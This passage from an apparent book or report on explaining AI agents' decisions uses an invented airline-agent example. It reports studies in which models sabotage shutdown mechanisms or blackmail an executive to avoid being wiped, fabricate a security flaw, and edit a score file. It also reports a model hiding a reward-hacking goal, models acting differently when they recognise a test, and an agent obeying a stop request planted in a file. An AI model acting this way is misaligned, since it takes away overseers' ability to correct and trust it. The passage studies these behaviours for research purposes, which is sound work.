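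In an experiment on choice blindness, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. In the other cases they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited details that appeared only in the rejected photograph. Lindsey's experiment with the planted word is similar, although his model usually answered that it had not meant to write the word. That may be because the word was plainly out of place, whereas the two faces could look alike.

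Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using common beliefs about why people act. The explanations their subjects gave resembled the guesses of outsiders who had only heard a description of the situation. An LLM has learnt many of these beliefs from its training text, so it can write a plausible human reason for almost any action, whether or not that reason contributed to the action.

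A model's explanation may be useful even if the model cannot observe its own mechanism. People can't observe theirs either, but their stated reasons often help others understand and predict them. It is also unreasonable to expect a model to list every influence on its answer when no person could do so.

But the comparison does not make any particular explanation true. Once someone has counted the shoppers' choices, their own account of the fabric no longer explains the pattern well. People have also learned from long experience when to trust one another's reasons. A man who says he took an umbrella because it was raining is usually right, and his listeners know this because they take umbrellas for the same reason. Nobody has such experience with a new model, and experience with the previous one may not carry over, as the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra shows. One person's mistaken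 account of their reasons also affects few people, whereas an airline's agent can give the same mistaken account to thousands of passengers.

The airline's engineer can also run the agent again from the same starting point with one line of the prompt removed. Nisbett and Wilson could not run the equivalent test, because they had no way to send the same shopper back to the table with the stockings in a different order and no memory of the first visit.

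## Rerunning the agent under changed conditions

An observer who only watches an agent can fit many goals to its behaviour, but an engineer who can change the agent's situation and run it again can test rival explanations, as long as they predict different results. In the airline case, two explanations for the cancellation fit the log: the change fee, which the agent gave as its reason, and the old note "customer wants to cancel", which the engineer suspects. Waiving the fee should make cancellations rarer if the agent's explanation is right, and removing the note should do so if the engineer's is.

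### How many runs a claim needs

The engineer builds a copy of the booking system, so that no real ticket disappears, and restores the prompt, fares and booking to what they were when the passenger wrote. Until now the example has assumed that the agent always cancels when the note is there. Real agents choose their tokens partly at random, so suppose instead that the note only makes cancelling very likely. In these invented results, the agent changes the date whenever it doesn't cancel:

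| Condition | Runs | Cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as it was | 100 | 88 |
| Note replaced with "customer likes window seats" | 100 | 6 |
| Note kept, change fee waived | 100 | 86 |

She replaces the note instead of deleting it, in case the mere presence of a note affects the agent.

The note raised the cancellation rate by 82 percentage points. Another 300 runs would give slightly different counts, so she calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true difference in about 95 of 100 such experiments. For rates p₁ and p₂ from n runs each, it is approximately

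p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √( (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n ).

The interval for the note runs from 74 to 90 points. The difference for the fee is 2 points, with an interval from −7 to 11. The fee was therefore not the main reason while the note was in the prompt, but it may have had a small effect. Narrowing the fee's interval to 3 points either side would take about 1,000 runs in each condition, because halving the width takes four times as many runs. To find out whether the fee matters when the note is absent, she would need a fourth condition with both changes.

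A large effect takes far fewer runs to detect. If the agent changed the date in a single rerun without the note, that would be weak evidence that the note matters, because the agent changes the date in 12% of runs even with the note. Five date changes in five reruns would be strong evidence, because if the note made no difference, that would happen in only about one in 40,000 sets of five.

### Models that resisted being shut down

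In 2025, researchers used this method to argue about why some models avoided being shut down. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models simple maths problems on a computer they could control by typing commands. Partway through, the models received a warning that the computer would shut down. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the prompt included the instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sabotaged the mechanism in some runs, while the Anthropic and Google models obeyed every time.

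Schlatter and colleagues tested whether self-preservation could explain the models' resistance to shutdown by changing the prompt in two ways. Replacing "allow yourself to be shut down" with "allow the machine to be shut down" reduced resistance in o3 but not in the other models. Adding that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would "never run again", increased resistance substantially in every model tested. This is consistent with a wish to survive, but they thought the models had probably recognised the situation as fictional. A model imitating stories about machines fighting for their lives might behave the same way.

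Later that month, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued instead in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* that the models had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this. They built a similar test and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. With no advance warning, Gemini complied at once in 7% of runs. When the prompt included a warning and an instruction to comply, this rose to 84%. When the prompt also ranked the shutdown above every other instruction, compliance rose to 100%, and it stayed there when the prompt added that a newer model would replace Gemini. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting under the clarified prompts, in 500 runs each.

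The 7% covers only runs in which Gemini immediately requested the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted everything else as non-compliance, even though Gemini often just tried to submit its answers early or save them rather than sabotage the shutdown. The clarified prompt ranked the instructions, but it also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because the model had sometimes stopped issuing commands in the belief that this was how to accept the shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from clearer directions about how to comply.

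The rival explanations make different predictions about some of these changes but not others:

| Change to the test | If the model wants to survive | If the model wants to finish the task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shutdown comes after the task is finished | It still resists | It stops resisting | All three models complied in every run by Rajamanoharan and Nanda |
| The prompt says the model will never run again, or that a newer one will replace it | It resists more | No change | More resistance for Schlatter and colleagues; none for Rajamanoharan and Nanda, whose prompt also ranked the shutdown first |
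| The prompt ranks the shutdown above the task | It resists unless obedience is stronger | It resists unless obedience is stronger | No resistance for Rajamanoharan and Nanda; some for Schlatter and colleagues |

The ranking of instructions attracted most of the attention, but it hardly separates the two motives, because a sufficiently obedient model would comply whichever motive it had. Moving the shutdown to the end of the task separates them better. The models always complied in that condition, which is evidence against a strong wish to survive, although Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that the models could still have a weak one.

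Palisade replied that unclear instructions could not be the whole explanation. In its strictest prompt, it told models that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction", and some still resisted. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* (2025) reports that stricter instructions reduced resistance in most models but raised it from 93% to 97% in xAI's Grok 4. Palisade thought the most likely cause was training that had taught some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions.

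The philosopher David Thorstad gives different figures for Grok 4 in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), reporting that its resistance fell to 72% with a plain instruction to comply and to 2% with the strictest one. The two accounts may differ because the instructions were in different parts of the prompt. Palisade found that models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which the developer writes, than when it was in the user's message. Thorstad also points out that the problem lay largely with one of the thirteen models in Palisade's later study. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, similarly concludes that this and related experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but not that it is common.

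By this point the two sides agreed that the models were mostly trying to finish the task, but disagreed on whether the models misunderstood which instruction took priority or understood it and disobeyed. When Palisade asked models to repeat their instructions and report what they had done, some copied the instruction correctly and then reported doing the opposite. In those runs the model had not simply missed the instruction, but it may still have taken it as part of a puzzle. Gemini's output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of its non-compliant runs without the advance warning, and in 89% of the smaller number with it.

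Readers of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post also disputed what self-preservation means. One argued that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is the very reasoning that worries people, because almost any goal is harder to achieve after a shutdown. The reply was that another sentence in the prompt can override a goal taken from the prompt, but might not override a goal that the model carries from one situation to the next. The reruns support this distinction, since a few sentences were often enough to remove the behaviour.

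A small replication shows how much the number of runs matters. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* reports a one-week project in which o4-mini resisted shutdown in 15 of 100 runs, with a confidence interval of 8% to 22%. Palisade found a rate of 23.4% in 1,000 runs of the same condition, with an interval of 20.9% to 26.1%. BlueDot attributes the gap to its smaller sample, but chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty, so the set-ups may have differed slightly. With prompts based on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's, o4-mini resisted in 0 of 100 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

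### Later tests of the same question

Palisade Research reported in February 2026 that it had reproduced shutdown resistance on a physical robot. It also reported that, in simulated trials, instructions to allow the shutdown reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. Other groups tried to vary one possible cause at a time. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) built seven realistic office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the agent has to save a training run before a cost-control system ends it, and the shortcut is to disable that system. Ten models did eight versions of each task, repeating each version three times.

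The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while adding an existential threat had no comparable effect. This supports the view that models break rules mainly to finish tasks. But each version had only 210 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the shortcuts, so the study could easily have missed a small effect of the threat.

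The most recent tests, in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), use current models. Each test cuts off a recording of an agent's work at some point, adds a request to stop and lets a model continue. The models had a tool for checking whether the request came from the authorised operator. In 63,000 tests of seven models, the share of responses that didn't comply was 0.8% on one programming benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers.

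Without the checking tool and its instructions, non-compliance on the second benchmark rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0% to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Doubt about who sent the request seems to explain much of this rise, but it cannot explain all non-compliance, because 61% of the non-compliant responses in the developer sessions came after the tool had confirmed the request was genuine. An agent may also obey for a poor reason. When Biyani and colleagues hid an unauthorised stop request in a file or query result that the agent read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs and Qwen in none.

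### Resampling the reasoning

Researchers can also test a single sentence in a chain of thought by cutting the text just before it and letting the model continue from there many times. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to an Anthropic scenario in which an AI assistant reads in company emails that an executive is having an affair and will wipe it at 5 pm. Models sometimes blackmail him, and their reasoning may include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

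To measure whether such sentences mattered, Macar and colleagues took 20 blackmail runs from each of four models and generated 100 continuations from every sentence. A model often returns to a removed idea a few lines later, so they kept resampling until it stopped reappearing. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind of sentence. Removing them made almost no difference to the outcome, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence between 0.001 and 0.003, where 0 means no change. For a yes-or-no outcome, 0.003 is roughly the difference between a 50% and a 54% chance. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive about the affair, had more influence.

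Macar and colleagues conclude that the models' statements about survival did not meaningfully drive the blackmail. They call this a null finding, because a motive can influence a model without appearing in its text. The method tests whether writing a reason down affects the action. The airline's engineer could use it on the sentence "The change fee is high, so I will cancel and rebook". If the agent still cancelled in about 88% of continuations that never mentioned the fee, the sentence would have had little effect on the decision, and she would still have to find the note some other way.

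An experimenter who replaces sentences in a model's reasoning should let the model write the replacements. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences that discouraged blackmail, the blackmail rate barely changed, and the models often ignored or overwrote the insertions. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at the same point reduced blackmail much more, in some cases to zero. An experimenter who used only handwritten edits could wrongly conclude that the reasoning had no effect.

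Sometimes no single sentence in the reasoning is responsible for a model's answer. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of an unmentioned hint and copied increasingly long portions of it into a prompt without the hint. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they added sentences. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many steps, so a reader looking for one false statement may not find any.

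### Testing the factors an explanation names

An airline that relies on its agent's explanations could routinely check them with reruns. *Necessary or Sufficient?* tested the explanations of eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families this way. In one task, a model read a client's profile with 18 facts, recommended one of 13 financial advisors and named the three facts that had influenced it most. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt and named the three riskiest features. The researchers then scored each fact's necessity from 0 to 1 by how often the decision changed in three runs when they changed that fact. They scored its sufficiency by how often the decision stayed the same when that fact was the only changeable one left.

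The models' rankings of their three reasons agreed only moderately with these scores. In the risk task, the average correlation was about 0.43 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency. In the advisor task, it was about 0.35 for both, and a fact the model had not named scored higher than its weakest named fact in about 58% of cases on either measure.

The 58% figure is less bad than it sounds, because each profile had 15 unnamed facts and each change was run only three times. With scores that rough, the highest of the 15 will sometimes beat the lowest of the three named facts by luck. In the risk task, where at most one feature was left unnamed, the figures were 26% for necessity and 9% for sufficiency. More reasoning also seemed to help. As GPT-5.4's reasoning effort rose from none to high, the share of advisor explanations that left out a fact with a higher sufficiency score fell from 76%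 to 40%, though the ranking of the named facts did not improve as consistently. The reasons these models list are therefore a reasonable place to start an investigation, but an engineer who checked only those would often miss something important.

An item can also have low necessity but high sufficiency. Suppose the airline's standing instructions said to cancel whenever the fee exceeded $150, and either this rule or the old note was enough to make the agent cancel. Each would have a necessity of zero, as with two copies of the same note, because the agent would still cancel without it. But each would have a sufficiency of 1, because the agent would cancel if it were the only one kept. Testing every combination would show how the items interact, but ten suspect items have 1,024 combinations, which would take more than 100,000 runs at 100 runs each.

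### When the situation is not the same

A rerun explains the original behaviour only if the agent responds to the edited situation as it would to a real one. The "never run again" warning is unlikely to appear in ordinary work, and a model that suspects a test may behave differently. Building tests from recordings of real work reduces this problem. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were significantly less likely to recognise a test when it was built from developers' conversations than when it was built from benchmarks. However, the model in a test built from recordings may be continuing work that another model began, which could affect its choices.

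The original situation may also no longer exist. Suppliers replace hosted models, sometimes within months, and websites and fares change daily. The Hugging Face investigators could not rerun most of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated the model. If the airline has kept the full prompt and every tool result, the engineer can replay the run up to any step and see what the agent does next. But if the agent then makes a call it did not make in the original run, the recording contains no reply, and she needs a simulated booking system to supply one. Any mistake in the simulation could change the result. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, she can test its successor, but that only shows how the successor behaves.

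### A tendency and a single act

In this invented example, the agent cancels in 88 of the engineer's 100 reruns with the note and 6 of the 100 without it. The note makes cancellations much more common, but the passenger asked about one cancellation, which might have happened anyway. At most 6 of the 88 cancellations would have happened without the note, so the chance that the passenger's cancellation depended on the note is at least 82/88, or 93%. The computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived bounds of this kind in 2000, and *Necessary or Sufficient?* builds on their work.

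With a weaker cause, the same calculation shows very little about a single act. Suppose the agent cancelled in 60% of runs with the note and 50% of runs without it. If the note never prevented a cancellation, it made the difference in 10 of every 60 cancellations, or 17%. But if it prevented some cancellations while causing others, it could have made the difference in as many as 50 of every 60, or 83%. More runs would measure the two rates more precisely but would not narrow this range, because nobody can observe the same run both with and without the note.

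If the engineer had stored the random draws, she could replay the passenger's run with the same draws and a different note. The replay would give a definite answer, but one that depends partly on how the software turns draws into tokens. Two programs can give every token the same probability and still pick different tokens from the same draw, so one replay might end in a cancellation and the other in a date change. Most companies that rent out models don't let customers control the draws this closely. The engineer can tell the regulator how often the note leads to a cancellation, but unless the effect is as large as in her first results, she can't tell the passenger with much confidence that the note determined the outcome in her case.

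## Reading the network's internal computations

The engineer's reruns showed that the old note led the agent to cancel, but she tested the note only because she already suspected it. Other causes, such as a suspicion of being tested or a habit left over from training, never appear in the text, so she cannot delete them from a prompt. If she has the network's weights, she can read its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text, and look for a cause the agent never wrote down. She can then change those numbers partway through the computation and see whether the agent acts differently.

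The second step is essential because the word "cancel" in the note may by itself produce a pattern of activity associated with the idea of cancelling, whether or not that pattern affects the decision.

### From neurons to features

An LLM passes each token through a stack of layers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and layers of artificial neurons then process the result. A single neuron is hard to interpret because it often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers think this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

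A sparse autoencoder is a second network designed to separate the concepts. It learns to rebuild the first network's activations by adding together patterns from a long list, called features, and training penalises it for using many at once. A researcher labels a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as a particular place or a type of bug in computer code, but others do not.

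### Building an attribution graph

Features show what a network represents at some point, but not how it gets from the prompt to the output. For that, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the attribution graph, a diagram of how the features active on one prompt lead to one output token. The team, at Anthropic, makes one as follows:

1. They train a replacement for the model's neuron layers. It is a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder, and it predicts what the neuron layers will output from what goes into them. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.
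2. They run the original model on the prompt and copy two things into the replacement. One is the attention pattern, which sets how much each token draws on each earlier token. The other is a set of error terms that make up the difference between the two models' activations.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. They prune the graph, keeping the features and connections with the most influence on the output.
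5. They group features with similar roles and label the groups by hand.
6. They return to the original model, suppress one group at a time, and check whether the later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

In the third step, the contribution of feature s to feature t is

A = a × w,

where a is how active s is and w is the strength of the connection between them. Because the attention pattern is fixed, the contributions to a feature add up to its total input. In an invented graph for the airline's agent, a feature for "request to cancel" has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature for "call the cancellation function", so it contributes 2. A feature for "high fee" contributes 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, and the error terms contribute 0.7. Two thirds of the total input of 3 therefore comes from the request to cancel, a tenth comes from the fee, and nobody can interpret the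 rest.

The error terms make the replacement's output exactly match the original's on that prompt, whether or not the two work the same way. Without them, the best replacement for a smaller research model matched the original's most likely next token only half the time. The test used prompts on which the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate would probably be higher on easier text.

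Pruning, like any other simplification, makes an explanation easier to interpret but less reliable. One graph of how a model completed an acronym had 236 nodes after light pruning and 55 at the usual setting. Its completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes does not come from error terms, fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can answer "36+59" without writing any steps. The attribution graph shows two calculations running in parallel. One is approximate and combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "a sum near 92". The other deals only with the last digits and uses the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

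In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The model did combine the 6 with the 9, but the graph shows no carrying step. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learnt to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learnt to add separately.

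Interventions on the model support the graph, which correctly predicts which part of the answer will change, but not always what it will change to. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the approximate calculation was almost unaffected, and the model confidently answered 98, with the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. When they suppressed "ends in 9" instead, it answered 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 8 in the first answer, since 9 plus 9 ends in 8, but not the 1 in the second, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2.

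The model also uses the memorised fact about 6 and 9 outside arithmetic questions. The same feature is active when the model completes an academic citation for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the feature helps the model add 36 to 1959 and arrive at 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the model wrote 1998. Because the explanation predicts the effect of a change in such a different setting, it is unlikely to hold for only one prompt.

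### A borrowed answer and a hidden goal

Internal evidence can also show whether a model's written reasoning is honest in a particular case. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had already got 4 as the answer. The model cannot calculate that cosine unaided. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as though it had worked it out, and then multiplied by 5. The graph showed that the 0.8 came from dividing the suggested answer by 5. Suppressing the features for "4" or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8.

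The hint test described earlier shows only that a hint changed an answer. This graph also shows the false step and where it came from. But Lindsey and colleagues already had a clear guess about what they would find, and the graph does not explain why the model used the suggestion.

They also studied a model that had learnt to keep a goal secret. Other researchers had trained it to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and had penalised it for mentioning those biases. A feature for the biases was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of 100 when the same questions appeared without the conversational format.

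One supposed bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability that the model would start such a verse from about 48% to 12%. Another supposed bias favoured chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient for soup, the model answered "chocolate", mostly because of a direct association between recipes and chocolate. The bias features had little influence, but suppressing them still changed the answer to "vegetables". So the hidden goal was necessary for both answers, but "it was trying to please the reward model" explains the verse much more fully than the soup answer.

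Someone who saw only the two answers could not have told them apart in this way. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that any goal fits any behaviour does not apply to this kind of evidence. However, the researchers knew the goal beforehand, while an engineer who suspects nothing would have to notice one feature among millions.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and they believe they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms even in those.

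The error terms give one measure of what is missing. In a representative unpruned graph of the smaller research model, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt entirely through features, while the other 39% passed through at least one error term. Error terms can account for far more on unusual prompts. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, almost everything active on the scrambled words was error, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

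The graphs also take attention as given, which is a more serious gap for the airline. Ameisen and colleagues use the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model says "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. A graph of the cancellation would probably show that the agent cancelled because an old note mentioned cancelling, which the engineer already knows. She would still want to know why the agent gave the old note more weight than the passenger's new message, and that depends on attention.

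A graph of active features also leaves out the inactive ones, which can be part of the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that a familiar name suppresses. If the model invents facts about someone, the explanation may be that these features were inactive, but the graph would not show them. The airline's engineer might have the same trouble explaining why the agent didn't stop and ask.

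The replacement model can also get the mechanism wrong. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both models and compared the effects. The effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew from layer to layer, and the graph's predictions were much worse many layers later. Researchers can also mislabel features, even in arithmetic. When they tested features on every pair of two-digit numbers, they found that they had mislabelled several from reading examples. For example, they had thought the feature for "6 plus 9" meant "the sum ends in 5".

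Anyone with a suitable model can now look for such faults. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making these graphs from models with published weights. Neuronpedia reports that a group including researchers from Google DeepMind and EleutherAI has since replicated and extended the work. An airline that rents a closed model cannot use the software on that model.

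### Words the model is ready to say

A method published in July 2026 gives up the wiring diagram and asks a simpler question: which words is the model disposed to say, now or later, because of its present internal state? Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call their tool the Jacobian lens. They make a small change to the activations at one layer and work out how much it shifts the activations at the final layer, for the same token and all later ones. Averaging over 1,000 varied texts gives a table of numbers J for each layer. For an activation h,

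scores = W × J × h,

apart from a rescaling step, where W is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token. The highest scores form a short list of words. Averaging is meant to pick out what an activation tends to make the model say in general, rather than its effect in one text.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears on the list, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer matching the new concept in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

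These patterns make up only a small part of what the model represents. In another test with 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of each middle step into the part that the lens can express in words and the rest. The expressible part accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variation. Swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the rest changed the answer in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they also stopped the rest from influencing the expressible part.

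Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the difference between an image that comes to mind and the unnoticed processing that keeps a reader's posture steady. The method can miss information that a model is using, which matters for agents. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the internal patterns that the lens reads. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. It plainly used the language for both tasks, but only naming the author depended on the patterns that the lens reads.

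If the airline's agent cancels from habit whenever it reads the word "cancel", the lens may therefore show nothing that caused the cancellation. The lens also detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "customer wants to cancel" would have to appear as separate words.

### Audits of agents before release

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to agents' actions, including cases from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one case, the model had to find a security flaw in a codebase, failed, and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. At the comma where it changed course, the list included "panic". "Fake" appeared as the model wrote that it would add something, before it had written anything that suggested deception. In another case, the model had to improve a system's performance score and edited the file that held the score. "Manipulation"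 appeared as it typed the false values.

These readings come from before and during the action, which makes them better evidence than the Replit agent's later statement that it had "panicked". They still show only that the model was disposed to say "panic", not that anything like panic led to the fabrication. To test that, an investigator would need to remove the pattern and see whether the model still invented a flaw. The cases are also selected examples, and without knowing how often "fake" or "panic" appears in runs where the agent behaves well, nobody can say how much one appearance proves.

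The strongest test in the paper concerns Sonnet 4.5 and the scenario in which an AI assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. While the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The first pair is weak evidence of a motive, because any reader who follows the story would think of those words. The researchers tested the second pair by removing the patterns for about thirty words to do with tests and fiction:

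| Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario | Unchanged | Patterns removed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Runs in which it attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The model therefore behaved well partly because it had recognised a test. In the other 167 runs it still did not attempt blackmail, often because it reasoned that blackmail was wrong. The written record alone could not have established this explanation. The engineer could use the same procedure to check whether the agent's suspicion that the booking system was a copy had affected her reruns of the cancellation.

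### Training a model to read activations

An activation oracle answers questions about a model's activations in sentences, whereas the lens produces a list of words that someone has to interpret. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to do this on a varied set of tasks. The oracle is a lightly retrained copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question, such as "What is this model trying to do?", with activations recorded from the model under study in place of some of the words. Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on tests of uncovering hidden facts about a model.

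Like the agent's own answers, an oracle's fluent answer may be unreliable, because the oracle is itself an LLM and could give a likely answer based on general knowledge instead of reading the activations. It also doesn't indicate how sure it is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence. The tests used models trained to hold a secret word that never appeared in their output, so the researchers knew the right answer. Across four oracles, with 6,000 samples for each combination of oracle and method, the best method was to list the possible answers in advance and have the oracle score each one. This improved both accuracy and the confidence estimates.

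The airline's engineer could list "the fee", "the old note" and "the fare rules" as possible causes. If the true cause is not on her list, every answer available to the oracle is wrong. A policy graph that lacks the right predicate has the same problem.

An oracle may also miss information in an activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what an activation contains and what an oracle can put into words, and describes retrained oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle finds no sign of an intention to deceive, that is weak evidence of honesty unless someone has shown that the same oracle can detect such an intention when it exists.

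### How far can this go?

Researchers disagree about whether these methods will ever explain most of what a network does. Optimists can point out that every number in a network is open to inspection and that any experiment on it can be repeated exactly, neither of which is true of a brain. The unexplained part of the attribution graphs also shrank as Ameisen and colleagues added features, although each increase helped less than the last. Another option is to build networks that are easier to read. In late 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small language models with most of their weights fixed at zero and found much simpler circuits in them, but the models were somewhat less capable.

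In April 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. That is ambitious, but detecting a problem requires much less than explaining a whole network.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team became more pessimistic in 2025. In March it reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful request. A linear probe is about the simplest tool available, a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, and in December it argued that researchers should pick a concrete problem, try simple methods first and measure whether they help, instead of aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team had already taken this approach in its study of shutdown.

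The result with probes is a fair criticism of sparse autoencoders as detectors, but it is a weaker objection to using them for explanation. A probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, and part of the appeal of sparse autoencoders is that their features might reveal something nobody had thought to label. A probe that detects a harmful request also does not show whether the model's response depended on what the probe detected.

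Horvitz and West warned in June 2026 that understanding of AI is falling behind its capabilities. The examples above fit their warning. The most detailed graphs are of a 2024 model answering short prompts, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face produced transcripts up to millions of tokens long. But few questions about a single action require a full account of the network, so the DeepMind team's more modest aims may often be enough.

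### From one token to a whole run

Each attribution graph explains one token. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that understanding the circuits takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. If each token took three hours, one person would need about nine months to explain the 500 tokens that the airline's agent wrote, and about 1,500 years for an agent that made 2,000 calls to its model and wrote 500 tokens each time. Better software will reduce these times, but the airline's prompt is also far longer than those in the published examples.

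The Jacobian lens takes much less computation to run, but its output is hard to read because there is so much of it. Listing ten words for each of 500 tokens at 25 layers produces 125,000 words, about the length of a long novel.

Most of those tokens don't need an explanation. Once the agent starts writing the name of the cancellation function, the rest of the tool call follows almost automatically. The engineer can resample the run from different points, as Macar and colleagues did, to find where the outcome could still change, and examine the network only there. She can also examine each model call separately, because the calls influence one another only through text and saved notes. This works best when the decision depends on a few tokens rather than on many small influences.

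For a whole run, a reliable internal explanation would have to do the following:

- It identifies the steps at which a different choice would have changed the outcome.
- For each of those steps, it names an internal state, and says which earlier text or tool result produced it.
- It predicts what the agent will do if someone changes that state, and the prediction comes true in repeated runs. Changes of the same size to unrelated states have no such effect.
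- It reports how much of the effect remains unexplained.
- The method behind it has a known error rate on agents in which researchers have planted the cause themselves.

Suppose the engineer finds a pattern that seems to represent the old note as a current request. The agent cancels in 88% of runs with the note in the prompt and in 6% without it. When she removes the pattern but leaves the note in place, the rate falls to 30%. The pattern then accounts for 58 of the 82 percentage points that the note adds, or about 71%. If removing other patterns of the same size leaves the rate near 88%, she can say that the agent cancelled largely because it treated an old note as a new request. She still cannot explain the remaining 29% of the note's effect.

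None of the studies above does all this for a complete run. The blackmail experiment comes closest because it changes a named internal state and counts the outcomes over many runs, but it covers only one decision in a scenario the researchers wrote. The cases from the Opus 4.6 audit involve longer tasks and more realistic actions, but the published evidence for them consists of internal readings, with no test of what would have happened otherwise.

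## Explanations written for people, and what the law requires

The engineer can support her account of the cancellation with log lines, reruns and perhaps a pattern inside the network. The passenger will see a few sentences in a chat window, which the airline will probably have an LLM write. That LLM may not be the model that cancelled her booking. The passenger cannot rerun the agent, so she has to judge the explanation largely by how it reads. Montese and colleagues object to having LLMs write such explanations. When Vineis and colleagues had an LLM write narratives straight from execution traces, the narratives were often unfaithful to the traces. Two groups have tried to give the LLM a firmer basis for its explanations.

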